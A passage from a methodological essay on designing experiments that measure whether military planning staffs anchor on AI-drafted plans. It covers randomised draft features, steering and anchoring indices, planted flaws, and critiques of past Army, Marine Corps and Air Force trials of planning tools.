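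Most people in the scenario planned first, so most of the omissions would be expected to come from that group. If the methods were evenly balanced, 12 people wrote their own list first and 6 did not, so the omission appeared in 4 of 12 cases and 1 of 6. With so few people, those rates are too close to show that planning first makes things worse. The paper also gives the number of omissions as three in one place and five in another. If five is right, at least three people seem to have listed the missing courses themselves and dropped them after seeing Weasel's list, which would mean that having their own answer did not always stop people from adopting the machine's mistake.

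When a military staff sketches its own plan before seeing the AI draft, the experimenter has a record of what the staff preferred beforehand. Suppose five of eight sketches move the civilians in waves, but only two of the eight final plans do. At least three staffs changed to the draft's solution after reading it. They may have changed for good reasons, but the draft did not influence them by coming first. But a staff can also anchor on its own sketch, as Tversky and Kahneman's students anchored on their own unfinished arithmetic.

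Another possible remedy is to give staffs two dissimilar drafts, one with a single convoy and one with waves. Hayes and colleagues note that the flight-planning study suggested showing several computer solutions at once but did not test the idea. Two conflicting drafts force a staff to compare at least two options, but may also lead it to choose between those two without considering others. The experimenter should compare these staffs with staffs given one draft and with unaided staffs, and should vary which draft is on top. Two drafts also take longer to read, so observers need to record the time.

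Adding all five groups to the evacuation study (unaided staffs with ten hours, and staffs with a human draft, a changed label, a later draft or two drafts) would take 40 more staffs, or 240 officers. Few institutions could supply that many. An army that is deciding whether to allow AI drafts can start by comparing staffs that have a draft with staffs that do not. If it has already decided to use AI drafts, the group with a later draft is the most useful addition, because a commander can adopt that procedure with almost no extra resources.

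### When unaided staffs use a chatbot

An unaided staff may not stay unaided, because any officer with a phone can ask a chatbot for a plan.

Suppose two of the eight unaided staffs do this, the chatbot proposes a single convoy, and these two staffs then choose a single convoy as often as staffs with an official draft. The expected share of single convoys in the unaided group rises from 37.5 percent to 50 percent (0.75 × 37.5 + 0.25 × 87.5). The gap between the groups shrinks from 50 percentage points to 37.5, so the experiment understates the draft's influence by a quarter. If the chatbot proposed waves instead, the experiment would overstate the draft's influence.

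Hazra and colleagues had a related problem in their pilot studies, where participants copied the abstracts and edited them elsewhere. They built their own editor, disabled copying, added illustrated instructions and made participants answer screening questions before starting. A military experiment can go further by collecting phones and using computers without an outside connection. Running all the staffs at the same time in separate rooms also stops officers from passing a draft to friends in another group.

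Some staffs in the unaided group may use a chatbot anyway, so the experimenter should ask about this afterwards and promise that honest answers will have no consequences. The experimenter should still count these staffs in the group they were randomly assigned to. They probably differ from the rest, perhaps because they ran short of time or ideas, so dropping them would leave an unusually capable unaided group.

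A ban on chatbots also makes the experiment less like a headquarters where officers use them every day. The experimenter could instead give every staff the same chatbot and give a finished draft only to some. This comparison measures the effect of receiving a draft rather than just being able to request one. It answers a narrower question, because some staffs without a draft will ask the chatbot to write one. The experimenter should save every conversation to identify those staffs.

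### What military trials could have detected

Armed forces have tested planning software with officers for more than twenty years, mostly to find out whether it saves time without lowering the quality of plans. The tests are better designed for that purpose than for studying anchoring.

An experiment at Fort Leavenworth, described in *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002), came close to the basic comparison. Eight majors and lieutenant colonels formed two teams of four and trained for a day. On the second day, both teams planned the same brigade operation, one by hand and the other with a set of tools that included CADET, the planning program from the blind grading test. On the third day, the teams swapped methods and planned a similar operation. Each time, a team had to produce three COA sketches and statements, plus a synchronization matrix for the COA it liked best, with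 no time limit. A later account by Kott and colleagues describes two teams of eight, but the original report gives a total of eight officers.

Swapping the methods was sensible because it cancels out lasting differences in skill between the teams and in difficulty between the missions. It does not remove the effects of practice with the tools or of a team's growing used to working together. Two teams are also too few to estimate how much their results would vary by chance. Rasch and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot claim statistical validity, but they write in their abstract that the experiment dispelled concerns about harm to the creative side of war, and Kott and colleagues repeat the claim.

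Those concerns included plans that an enemy could predict and a fixation on planning by the book. Rasch and colleagues saw no sign that the tools made plans less imaginative, which they explained by noting that the officers drew the COA themselves and the software only worked out the details. The experiment therefore could not have detected anchoring on a COA chosen by an AI.

The software could still have anchored the details. The officers changed only 10 to 15 percent of the entries in the matrix, which Rasch and colleagues interpreted as agreement with the rest. But the researchers also reported that officers had trouble understanding the matrices, which were unusually large and detailed, so the officers may have left most entries alone for that reason. A better test would have had both teams work out the same COA in detail, one by hand and one with the software. The researchers could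 then have counted how many of the software's entries the team working by hand also chose.

Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a more recent experiment at the US Army Command and General Staff College, in which 14 students carried out mission analysis by conventional methods. Two other students built a set of AI agents, language models each given their own instructions and documents, to produce the same briefing. The 14 students took about five hours and the pair took two, or roughly 70 hours of labour against four. The article rates the AI briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, and 90 percent if slides that relied heavily on maps and diagrams are left out.

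The teams differed in size, tools and working time, so any difference between their briefings could have several causes. The larger team also had "minimal AI support", so it was not strictly unaided. A bigger problem for studying anchoring is that the score measures how close the AI's briefing came to one prepared by people who had not seen it, not how close people stay to a draft they have seen. To measure anchoring, the college would have needed another staff of 14 that started from the AI briefing.

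It might have been useful to observe such a staff even before it developed any courses of action (COAs), because one of the agents proposed criteria for evaluating them, and a staff that accepts an AI's criteria may later favour an AI's COA. According to the article, officers could accept polished output uncritically, but human validation reduces that risk. The trial did not measure how well people validate AI output.

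Another article in Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the college has also used language models in wargaming. In November 2025, students reviewed enemy reactions generated by an AI agent, and the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* credits the agent with uncovering blind spots in COAs. These students resemble the group that receives a draft after making its own sketch, except that the agent responds to a COA instead of proposing one. The generated reactions could still anchor what a staff expects the enemy to do.

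At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a small number of students had a language model tool in four of the five planning exercises of the 2024–25 academic year, according to an article in War on the Rocks by a faculty member and a graduate. The students decided for themselves how much to use it. Surveys and the vendor's usage data showed that they used it most in mission analysis and less in later steps. Those who kept using it reported better answers, but the article suggests that they may have been self-selected.

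Comparing the plans of heavy and light users would be misleading because students turned to the tool more often when they worked outside their speciality, as one artillery officer did when he had to plan logistics or information operations. Someone who knows little about logistics may keep most of an AI's suggestions because he has few ideas of his own, and he might rely just as much on a colleague's. Random assignment would break the link between inexperience and AI use. The college also found that students often asked each other instead of the tool. This is a reason to study whole staffs, since an officer who would follow a draft when working alone may have a colleague who objects to it.

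In the US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, the best machine produced viable courses of action (COAs) about twice as often as people did. Neither rate comes from people who worked from a machine's COAs, so comparing the two cannot show anchoring. Adding such a group would not help much if viability remained the only measure. A team that copied the machine's COAs unread would match its score of 97 percent, and a team that checked every COA and fixed the bad ones could score at most 3 percentage points higher.

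The more accurate the machine is, the harder it is to tell careful users from careless ones by the quality of their results. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the DASH 3 team observed no hallucinations, but that planning algorithms made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. Researchers would learn far more about anchoring from how officers handle those errors than from the average quality of the COAs.

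*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team asked Donovan, a system based on GPT-4o, for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the problem thirty minutes into play, yet one member still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the flawed recommendation anchored the team and delayed needed changes.

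That reading is plausible, but the evidence comes from one team, and Wilcox and Metcalf call it anecdotal. Officers also overlook resource limits without AI, and this team did find the mistake. If a dozen teams had played the same game, half with Donovan's plan and half without it, the researchers could have compared how many teams in each group overlooked the limits and how long they took to notice.

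## Varying arbitrary features of the draft

Comparing staffs with and without a draft cannot separate anchoring from good advice if the AI used its own judgement to make the draft's choices. An experimenter can remove that judgement from parts of the draft by making some choices at random. For example, if a coin toss decides which of two piers the draft uses, the draft contains no information about which pier is better, so a staff that chooses a pier because the draft did is anchoring on the draft.

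### How a coin replaces the right answer

The evacuation study used a coin flip to assign a pier to each version of the draft, and separately randomized which staffs received each version. Therefore, if more staffs use the east pier after reading version A than after reading version B, the only systematic cause is the version they read.

The experimenter does not need to know which pier is better. If the east pier has an advantage that nobody noted in advance, such as shelter from the wind, staffs in both groups who discover it will move to that pier. This raises both groups' totals for the east pier but does not by itself create a gap between them.

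Judges also make decisions that have no agreed correct answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Englich and colleagues in which participants tossed two dice before choosing a criminal sentence. The mean sentence was 5.28 months when the dice added up to 3 and 7.81 months when they added up to 9. Researchers don't need to know the right sentence to tell that the dice should not have affected it.

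### Finding choices that could go either way

The experimenter first lists every choice in the AI's original draft that has at least two workable options, such as sites, timings and the units assigned to similar tasks. The list should exclude the plan's main idea, because too much else depends on it.

Experienced planners then choose between the options. They receive the same order, maps and data as the staffs but no draft, which could anchor them too, and they do not take part in the study later. For each candidate, they also say whether the other option would do just as well. Suppose 20 planners give these answers:

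| Candidate feature | Split | Either would do | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pier: east or west | 11–9 | 17 | Yes |
| Battalion on the road: 1st or 2nd | 10–10 | 19 | Yes |
| Reserve: sawmill or quarry | 9–11 | 15 | Yes |
| Headquarters: school or hilltop | 10–10 | 4 | No |
| Aid station: town or port | 17–3 | 5 | No |

The aid station's location is not arbitrary, because most planners see a better option. The headquarters' location is not arbitrary either. The planners split evenly between the two sites, but 16 of the 20 objected to the site they did not choose, so they disagree strongly rather than finding the sites equal. A staff that followed the draft on the headquarters might be giving up a well-founded view.

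The comparison between versions would remain unbiased if the options were uneven, but its meaning would change. If the east pier were clearly better, some staffs might choose it on its merits after version A drew their attention to it. An effect would also have less room to show, since a draft can add little to the use of a pier that nearly everyone uses anyway. Twenty planners give only a rough check, because even a 10–10 split is compatible with anything from about 30 to 70 percent of all planners preferring one option.

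Each option must also fit the rest of the plan. The three features in the table and the start time have two options each, so a planner can check all 16 combinations in an afternoon. If the 2nd Battalion's vehicles would block the only exit from the quarry, for example, the reserve cannot use the quarry when that battalion secures the road. The experimenter must then change the map or drop one of the features.

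An AI draft usually includes reasons for its choices, and a reason for choosing the east pier will not fit the version that chooses the west pier. The editor can delete the reasons or write a true and equally strong one for each pier. Deleting them is safer because it is hard to be sure that two reasons are equally persuasive.

After the staffs have planned with their randomly assigned versions of the draft, two people read every final order and record its features without knowing which version the staff had. The pier should be one item on a long checklist so that the readers cannot guess which features the experimenter varied. The experimenter also decides in advance how to count awkward cases. For instance, a staff that uses both piers might count as half a choice for each.

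### Two versions or eight

Versions A and B in the evacuation study differ in all four features at once, as well as in their planted flaws. A difference in the piers that staffs choose could therefore come from something other than the pier named in the draft. For example, a staff that notices the overloaded trucks in version A may stop trusting the rest of the draft, including its pier, while staffs with version B have a different error to find.

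Using all 16 combinations of the four features would separate their effects, but would also mean editing and checking 16 drafts. A fractional factorial design uses a chosen part of the full set. To build one here, write +1 for each option in version A and −1 for each option in version B. Take all eight combinations of pier, start time and battalion, and set the reserve site by multiplication:

reserve = pier × start × battalion

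| Draft | Pier | Start | Battalion | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East | 0300 | 1st | Sawmill |
| 2 | East | 0300 | 2nd | Quarry |
| 3 | East | 0500 | 1st | Quarry |
| 4 | East | 0500 | 2nd | Sawmill |
| 5 | West | 0300 | 1st | Quarry |
| 6 | West | 0300 | 2nd | Sawmill |
| 7 | West | 0500 | 1st | Sawmill |
| 8 | West | 0500 | 2nd | Quarry |

Draft 1 has the features of version A, and draft 8 has those of version B. If two staffs receive each draft, eight staffs read about the east pier and eight about the west, as in the bundled study. But now half of the staffs in each group have a 0300 start and half a 0500 start, and the battalions and reserve sites are balanced in the same way. The other features can no longer explain a difference in which pier the staffs choose, and the experiment needs no additional staffs.

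The design cannot distinguish the effects of some combinations of features. If the east pier were especially attractive with a 0300 start, the results would look the same as if the 1st Battalion were especially attractive with the sawmill. The fit check makes such effects less likely but cannot rule them out. An institution that can edit and check eight drafts properly should separate the features. The evacuation study keeps two versions because preparing two drafts carefully is better than preparing eight carelessly. Strictly, its result for the pier is therefore the effect of the whole version on the choice of pier.

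### The steering effect

The steering effect is how much more often a feature appears in final plans when the draft had it than when the draft had its alternative. For the pier:

steering effect = share choosing east after version A − share choosing east after version B

In the invented results, 7 of the 8 staffs with version A choose the east pier, compared with 3 of the 8 with version B. The steering effect is 7/8 − 3/8, or 0.50. It would be 0 if the draft made no difference and 1 if every staff copied it. Chance alone could produce a gap this large between two groups of eight, so the figure is only a rough estimate until the experimenter pools it with results for other features.

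The number is also the proportion of staffs that would follow the draft minus the proportion that would do the opposite. Staffs that would choose east whichever draft they received appear in both shares, so subtraction removes them. Assuming no staff would do the opposite, about half of all staffs would switch piers if the draft proposed the other one.

Counting agreement alone gives a more alarming figure of 75 percent, since 12 of the 16 staffs use their draft's pier (seven with version A and five with version B). But with groups of equal size, staffs that ignored the draft would still agree with it half the time on average. Agreement equals (1 + steering effect) / 2, so 75 percent agreement corresponds to a steering effect of 0.50.

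### Why one version is not enough

Counting how many staffs repeat the features of version A can mislead if there is no version B for comparison, though dropping version B would be cheaper. Engineers who have seen an example design often repeat parts of it, a tendency researchers call design fixation. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, argue that the repeated parts may simply be common ideas. If most engineers would think of a pump anyway, many who have seen an example with a pump will draw one, even if the example didn't influence them. An example also uses up obvious ideas, which leaves fewer new ones for the engineer to add. Perttula and Liikkanen call this the sampling probability effect.

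Perttula and Liikkanen asked 16 mechanical engineering students to spend 20 minutes inventing devices that water house plants. Half the students saw four example designs first. These students used an average of 6.0 types of solution that were not in the examples, compared with 13.0 in the other group. But the total number of types was almost the same, at 12.9 and 13.0, and no feature of the examples was significantly more common among students who had seen them. A separate water tank, for example, appeared in 55 percent of their ideas and 47 percent of the other group's. Perttula and Liikkanen concluded that the examples had used up ideas rather than caused copying.

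The experiment is weaker than the argument. The second group's figure for new types is identical to its total, so the researchers seem to have subtracted the examples' types from one group's count but not the other's. That alone would produce much of the gap between 6 and 13. The groups, with eight students each, were also too small to rule out copying. Based on the published standard deviations, the true figure for the water tank could be from about 15 percentage points lower to 30 points higher among the students who saw it.

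Still, the argument applies directly to plans. If an experimenter had only version A, seven out of eight staffs choosing the east pier would look like strong anchoring, even if the pier were so obvious that seven would choose it unaided. Here, four of the eight unaided staffs choose the east pier, so it is not an obvious choice.

However, unaided staffs differ from the others in more than not having read about a pier. In *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2017) reanalysed three design experiments. In two of them, participants who saw no example recorded more ideas, and more text-only ideas, while those who saw one developed their ideas in greater detail. An unaided staff might similarly write "move to the port" and let a battalion choose the pier, so a reader of the plan would have no pier to record. Staffs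 given version A and staffs given version B read equally detailed drafts, and both groups are equally likely to come up with a given idea on their own. The main result should therefore come from comparing these two groups.

Comparison with the unaided staffs can then show how much of the effect comes from each version. Version A raised the share choosing the east pier from 4/8 to 7/8, while version B lowered it only to 3/8. The staffs seemed to follow the draft more readily towards the east pier than towards the west, but a difference of two staffs is far too small to rely on.

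### Measuring the pull on quantities

A start time is a quantity, so the time a staff chooses can shift part of the way towards the one in the draft. The anchoring index can measure how far it shifts, as it did for estimates in the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

The index comes with a method for choosing the anchors. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) asked a calibration group to estimate quantities without an anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other people. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs the experiment, it covered 15 quantities, with 53 students in the calibration group and 103 who received anchors. The evacuation study can do the same with its 20 planners. If the 15th and 85th percentiles of their preferred start times are 0300 and 0500, both times are plausible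 but not typical.

In the invented results, the median start is 0330 after version A, which proposed 0300, and 0430 after version B, which proposed 0500. The medians are 60 minutes apart and the drafts 120 minutes apart:

anchoring index = (0430 − 0330) / (0500 − 0300) = 60 / 120 = 0.5

With unaided staffs, the experimenter can also calculate an index for each version. The index is the distance from the unaided median to the group's median, divided by the distance from the unaided median to the draft's time. If the unaided median is 0400, the index is 30/60, or 0.5, for both versions, so the two drafts influenced the staffs equally. This calculation needs a real unaided group. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* had no usable estimates from one and substituted an official disease figure, so its index mixes the effect of the anchor with people's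 ignorance of that figure. An experiment on start times could not make the same substitution, because there is no official figure for a start time.

An index of 0.5 can result from very different behaviour. All eight staffs with version A might have compromised at 0330, or four might have copied 0300 from the draft while the other four ignored it and chose 0400. The median is 0330 either way. The first pattern suggests that the staffs adjusted too little, and the second that half of them never reconsidered the time. The experimenter should publish all 16 start times along with the index.

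The result also depends on how far apart the drafts are. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* reports that estimates moved further as anchors became more distant, but that this effect levelled off. Drafts proposing midnight and 0800 might therefore move the medians little more than drafts proposing 0300 and 0500. The index would then fall because its denominator, the gap between the proposed times, is larger.

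Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, found a similar levelling off among players of a mobile game who forecast real events such as flight times. Players who opened an extra hint received either a high or a low figure at random, and the mean index was 0.61. That is not a fair benchmark for the start time, because most of the hints were true and relevant, so it was partly sensible to move towards them. An AI's proposed start time is closer to the hints in 12 further questions, which were invented predictions by a member of the game's team. These moved answers more than the facts had.

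Research on advice often uses another measure, the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved from a first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, cites a mean of about 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI. The measure requires a first estimate from each participant, so it suits only staffs that sketch a plan before they see the draft. When the advice contains information, as an estimate of cancer risk does, the measure includes justified reliance as well as anchoring.

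### Is following the draft in a tie a mistake?

Because the options are equal, a staff that accepts the draft's pier loses nothing and saves time. A steering effect of 0.50 may therefore reflect officers' efficiency rather than bias.

For a single plan, the objection is correct. A steering effect measured where the options are tied probably also overstates how much the draft would influence more important choices. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, gave people a hypothetical form for recording what medical care they would want near death, with boxes already ticked in favour of either prolonging life or comfort. The ticks affected choices about specific treatments such as dialysis, but had no detectable effect on the overall goal, where more than 75 percent chose comfort whichever form they received. The researchers note that such ticks did change overall goals in a study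 of real forms, so a strong preference does not always protect people. Still, a commander who hears that the draft steered half of the staffs on the pier should not assume that it would steer half of them on the main route.

### Making the draft's option worse

An experimenter can answer the objection by making the draft's option worse in steps and finding the step at which staffs abandon it. In the evacuation, the draft could always use the east pier, while every staff gets port data showing slower loading there, with the size of the delay varying between staffs. Each step also needs staffs who get the same data but no draft, because some people choose the slower pier without one. The first row of these invented results repeats the original study, and the other rows come from new staffs.

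| Extra loading time at the east pier | East, with version A | East, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 30 minutes | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| 60 minutes | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| 120 minutes | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Unaided staffs split evenly when the piers are equal, but staffs with the draft split evenly only when the east pier takes an hour longer. The draft's proposal of the east pier therefore offsets about an hour of extra loading time. Because the effect is measured in hours, a commander can weigh it against the hours a draft saves. When the east pier takes 120 minutes longer, nearly all the staffs with the draft choose the other pier, so they are not following the draft blindly.

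*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) used a similar comparison to study existing arrangements. It asked 486 students to make hypothetical decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students saw the options listed neutrally, and others read that one of them was already in place. Extrapolating from the results, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that two equally popular options would split 59 to 41 in favor of the one already in place, which corresponds to a steering effect of 0.18. An option that 39 percent of people would choose from a neutral list could win a narrow majority if it was already in place. The bias was smaller when people had stronger preferences.

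In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four earlier scenarios and found the bias in three. But an AI draft is only a proposal, so officers may give it up more easily than an existing arrangement.

When the draft recommends a worse option, the experiment can show that following the draft makes plans worse, which equally good options cannot show. It doesn't show why staffs follow the draft anyway. A staff may believe that the AI had another reason for choosing the east pier that outweighs losing half an hour. It may also think that the half hour doesn't matter because the ships wait until evening, although the falling number of unaided staffs who choose the east pier suggests that most staffs think it does. The worse option must still be defensible, because a pier that makes the plan fail is a planted error and tests whether staffs check the draft.

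The three new steps in the table require 48 more staffs. Varying several features in the same draft would require fewer. One staff's draft has an equal pier, a slightly worse reserve site and a clearly worse battalion, and the next staff's draft assigns these three levels to the features differently. Each staff then supplies evidence on three steps. Because loading minutes and battalion strength have no common unit, the experimenter can grade each option by the share of planners who chose it in the pre-test, much as Samuelson and Zeckhauser did with their neutral lists.

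### Telling staffs about the coin

Another way to answer the objection is to tell some staffs how the draft got its pier. A note with the draft could read, "A coin toss chose the pier. Other staffs have the other one." Staffs who read the note can't assume that the AI had a reason for the choice. If the steering effect disappears among them, staffs without the note probably followed the draft because they took its choice as advice. They were mistaken about this draft, but deferring to an adviser is not foolish in itself. If the effect remains, belief in the AI's reasons cannot fully explain it.

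Loewenstein and colleagues tested a similar disclosure with their medical forms. Among people who did not know about the ticked boxes in advance, the two forms produced a gap of 17 percentage points in how often people chose comfort for specific treatments. The gap was 10 points when the researchers explained beforehand that other participants had forms with the opposite boxes ticked. Some of the influence therefore seems to remain when a preselected choice is no longer a recommendation. *Default pull* also found an effect when participants divided money on a computer screen where one option appeared to have been left selected by accident. The selected option changed the average gift by up to 17 percent of the total.

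Other results disagree. In several experiments on the prices people put on goods, anchors that participants knew to be random had almost no effect. But *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023) found stronger anchoring when participants were told more about how the number had been set, contrary to its prediction. The test is worth running because these results are not a safe basis for predicting what a military staff would do.

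*Transparency effects on policy compliance* explains that disclosing a preselected option can strengthen its effect, since people may take the disclosure as an endorsement. A note that says only "the draft proposes the east pier" could have this effect, so the note must say that the pier was chosen at random. A general warning about bias can't replace that statement. In *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers’ Price Judgment*, researchers told some subjects that irrelevant information might affect them and asked them to avoid bias. Such a warning tests whether people can correct themselves, but a staff that heard it could still believe that the AI had picked the east pier for a reason.

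Any note about the pier also makes staffs look harder at it. To control for this, the experimenter can give another group a note that reads "check the choice of pier" and doesn't mention a coin. Suppose the steering effect is 0.50 with no note, 0.40 with the request to check and 0.10 with the coin disclosed. Closer attention would then account for 0.10 of the 0.40 drop, and learning that the choice of pier wasn't a recommendation would account for the other 0.30.

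Disclosure alone does not answer the tie-break objection, because staffs that know about the coin may still let it settle a tie. The stronger test combines disclosure with a worse option. If staffs know that a coin chose the east pier and have data showing that loading there takes an hour longer, but still choose it more often than unaided staffs do, they can't justify the choice by a tie or by the AI's supposed reasons. This test requires 16 more staffs, eight with the draft and the note and eight unaided. An army that can run only one follow-up to the original study should run this one.

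## Planting flaws in the draft and tracing their survival

An experimenter can plant an error in an AI draft and check whether staffs correct it. For example, a draft plan for evacuating 3,000 civilians might send 52-tonne trucks over a bridge that bears 40 tonnes. Nobody knows the best way to run the evacuation, so a staff that follows the draft to a slightly slower pier can still defend its plan. But any engineer can confirm that the trucks must not cross the bridge, so the planted error gives the experimenter one point with a known right answer.

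Before the experiment, experts must confirm that the planted flaw is an error and that staff could find it using the material they are given. Checking whether the flaw survives does not help grade the rest of the plan, which may otherwise be excellent.

### Five kinds of flaw

| Kind of flaw | Example in an evacuation draft | How a staff could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or timing | Fuel arrives two hours after the vehicles run dry | Redo the calculation |
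| Conflict with the order | The convoy uses a road that the division has closed | Reread the order |
| Unsupported assumption | The port's cranes are working | Look for the source of the claim |
| Omitted enemy response | Nothing protects the pier from mortars within range | Ask what the enemy would do |
| Fluent but unsound scheme | The reserve must cross the crowded bridge against the convoy | Play the plan through |

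An arithmetic or timing flaw tests whether officers recalculate the draft's numbers. The bridge flaw is also of this type, since a staff finds it by comparing two weights. Such flaws are realistic, because the AI tools at Fort Polk made time-distance errors of thirty to sixty minutes.

A planted flaw that contradicts the order, such as a route along a road the order says is closed, tests whether the staff still works from the order once it has a draft. The officers read the order during mission analysis, so if the route survives into the final plan, they have overlooked something they had already read.

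Unsupported assumptions need a more careful scoring rule. A staff may plan on the cranes working if it labels this as an assumption and asks the division to confirm it. The flaw counts as surviving only if the final order treats it as a fact that the cranes work.

Wargaming should expose an enemy response missing from the draft, but omissions are hard to see. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, explains that a reader has to notice what is missing instead of correcting what is on the page. Staffs working without an AI draft also overlook enemy actions, so the experimenter needs to know how often they do.

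A fluent but unsound scheme names a main effort, supporting efforts and a reserve in the correct form, so it passes a check of format and vocabulary. Planting one tests whether officers work out what would happen on the ground. Experts are most likely to disagree about this kind of flaw, so an experimenter should plant such a scheme only if nearly all of them call it an error.

The flaws that experts can confirm most easily are therefore the least like the errors of judgement that worry commanders most. The evacuation study still uses two easily confirmed flaws, the bridge and the fuel convoy, because with only eight staffs per version, a dispute over whether something was a flaw would ruin the result.

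### Writing a flaw and checking it

The experimenter starts by removing the draft's own mistakes. Otherwise, a staff that spends its time repairing one of them could look careless when only the planted flaw counts. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *FLAWS*, where they used language models to insert errors into machine-learning papers and then tested how well other models found them. They chose papers that had passed peer review because a model might otherwise report a serious mistake already in the paper and get no credit for it.

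The flaw then has to be consistent with the rest of the draft. If the text names the heavy trucks but the movement table still gives the speed of the light ones, an officer can spot the mismatch without thinking about the bridge. The editor must change the sketch, the statement and every table to match, and keep the original style.

Next, experts who had no part in writing the flaw try to defend it. Suppose ten engineers and logistics officers read the issued material and the passage about the trucks. One suggests that the trucks could cross empty while the civilians walk, and another that engineers could strengthen the bridge. The experimenter rules out both by giving the trucks an empty weight of 44 tonnes and the brigade no bridging equipment. The experts now agree that the trucks cannot cross. They also mark the two pages that prove it, which confirms that a staff needs no outside knowledge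 to find the flaw.

Experts who know about a flaw may find it obvious, so the experimenter also needs a find-the-error group. Eight more staffs receive version A and all the issued material, but are asked to look for serious errors instead of writing a plan. The experimenter must limit the number of errors they can list, because a staff that lists forty suspicions may include the trucks by luck. Xi and colleagues found that GPT 5, the best of the five models they tested, located the planted error in 19.2 percent of cases when they counted its three top-ranked passages and in 39.1 percent when they counted ten.

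If seven of the eight staffs list the bridge among the five errors they consider most serious, the flaw is findable, although with so few staffs the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. If only three list it, the flaw is too hard to find and the experimenter should replace it.

It would be unfair to expect the same rate from staffs writing a plan. Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 found flaws in papers more often when asked to look for errors than when asked for a general review. They also cite evidence that human reviewers judge each criterion less well when they judge several at once. A planning staff has to settle hundreds of details, and nobody has warned it about the bridge.

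### One flaw in each version

The evacuation study plants the bridge flaw in version A and the fuel flaw in version B. Each version is sound where the other is flawed, so staffs given version B show how often the bridge error occurs when it isn't planted, and staffs given version A do the same for the fuel error. Every staff that receives a draft gets one with a single serious error, which keeps the drafts roughly equal in quality.

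The invented results are:

| Error in the final plan | After version A | After version B | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks too heavy for the bridge | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Fuel arrives after vehicles run dry | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Flaw survival is the share of plans that contain the error after the draft with the flaw, minus the share that contain it after the draft without the flaw:

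flaw survival (bridge) = 5/8 − 1/8 = 0.50

flaw survival (fuel) = 3/8 − 1/8 = 0.25

Without version B, an experimenter would report that 63 percent of staffs kept the bridge flaw, although some might have chosen the heavy trucks on their own. Perttula and Liikkanen's warning about common ideas also applies to common mistakes. The groups are small, and if the versions made no difference, a gap as large as the bridge gap would still appear about 12 percent of the time.

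Version B proposes the light trucks, so it may save some staffs from a mistake they would otherwise make. Two unaided staffs overload the bridge, compared with five after version A and one after version B, so the flawed draft seems to have added three errors and the sound one to have prevented one. A commander who wants to know how much harm a bad draft does should compare version A with unaided planning, which gives a difference of 3/8, or about 0.38. Comparing version A with either version B or unaided planning requires every order to name the type of vehicle for each trip, because a staff that writes only "trucks" leaves the choice to a battalion, which could then make the error.

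This comparison works because the only road to the port crosses the bridge. Suppose instead that there were two routes, a northern one over a weak bridge and a southern one over a strong bridge, and that version A used the northern route and version B the southern. Every staff uses the heavy trucks and nobody checks a bridge, so every plan that goes north contains the error. If seven of the eight staffs with version A go north but only two of the eight with version B do, flaw survival would be 0.63. Neither group checked the bridges, but more of the version B staffs avoided the error by accident because they went south.

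Comparing only the staffs that went north would not fix this. Most of those with version A went there because their draft did, while the two with version B went against their draft and are probably unusual, so random assignment no longer makes the two groups comparable. A planted flaw should therefore concern something every plan has to do, such as crossing the only bridge or refuelling before fuel runs out.

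Planting five or six flaws in each draft would produce more data from the same staffs, but a staff that finds one serious error may start to check everything. Its later discoveries would then be weak evidence of how it treats a draft it trusts. This can happen even with one flaw per version. If staffs with version B find the late fuel convoy and then check their trucks as well, they will overload the bridge less often than staffs with a flawless draft would, and the comparison will overstate the survival of the bridge flaw. Adding a group with a flawless draft would test for this, but it would require eight more staffs.

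### Following a flaw from mission analysis to the order

The final order shows whether a flaw survived but not how. To find out, the experimenter collects the staff's papers at every step, records its discussions, and notes where anyone noticed the flaw, questioned it, repaired it or passed it on. In the evacuation study, the draft arrives after mission analysis, so the papers from that step show whether the staff had written down the bridge's limit before it saw the heavy trucks. The eight staffs with version A might leave this trail:

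| Staff | Bridge limit in mission analysis | Wargame | Briefing | Trucks in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Repaired | Light trucks presented | Light |
| 2 | Yes | Questioned, then kept | Not raised | Heavy |
| 3 | No | Not raised | Questioned and repaired | Light |
| 4 | Yes | Not raised | Not raised | Heavy |
| 5 | Yes | Repaired | Light trucks presented | Light |
| 6 | No | Not raised | Not raised | Heavy |
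| 7 | Yes | Questioned, then kept | Not raised | Heavy |
| 8 | No | Not raised | Not raised | Heavy |

The five surviving flaws are not equally strong evidence of anchoring. Staffs 6 and 8 never wrote down the limit, so they may have missed the flaw because of poor mission analysis unrelated to the draft. Staff 4 had the limit but never compared it with the trucks. Staffs 2 and 7 are the clearest cases of anchoring. In each, an officer asked whether the bridge would hold, and the staff kept the draft's trucks even though it had the data to answer the question.

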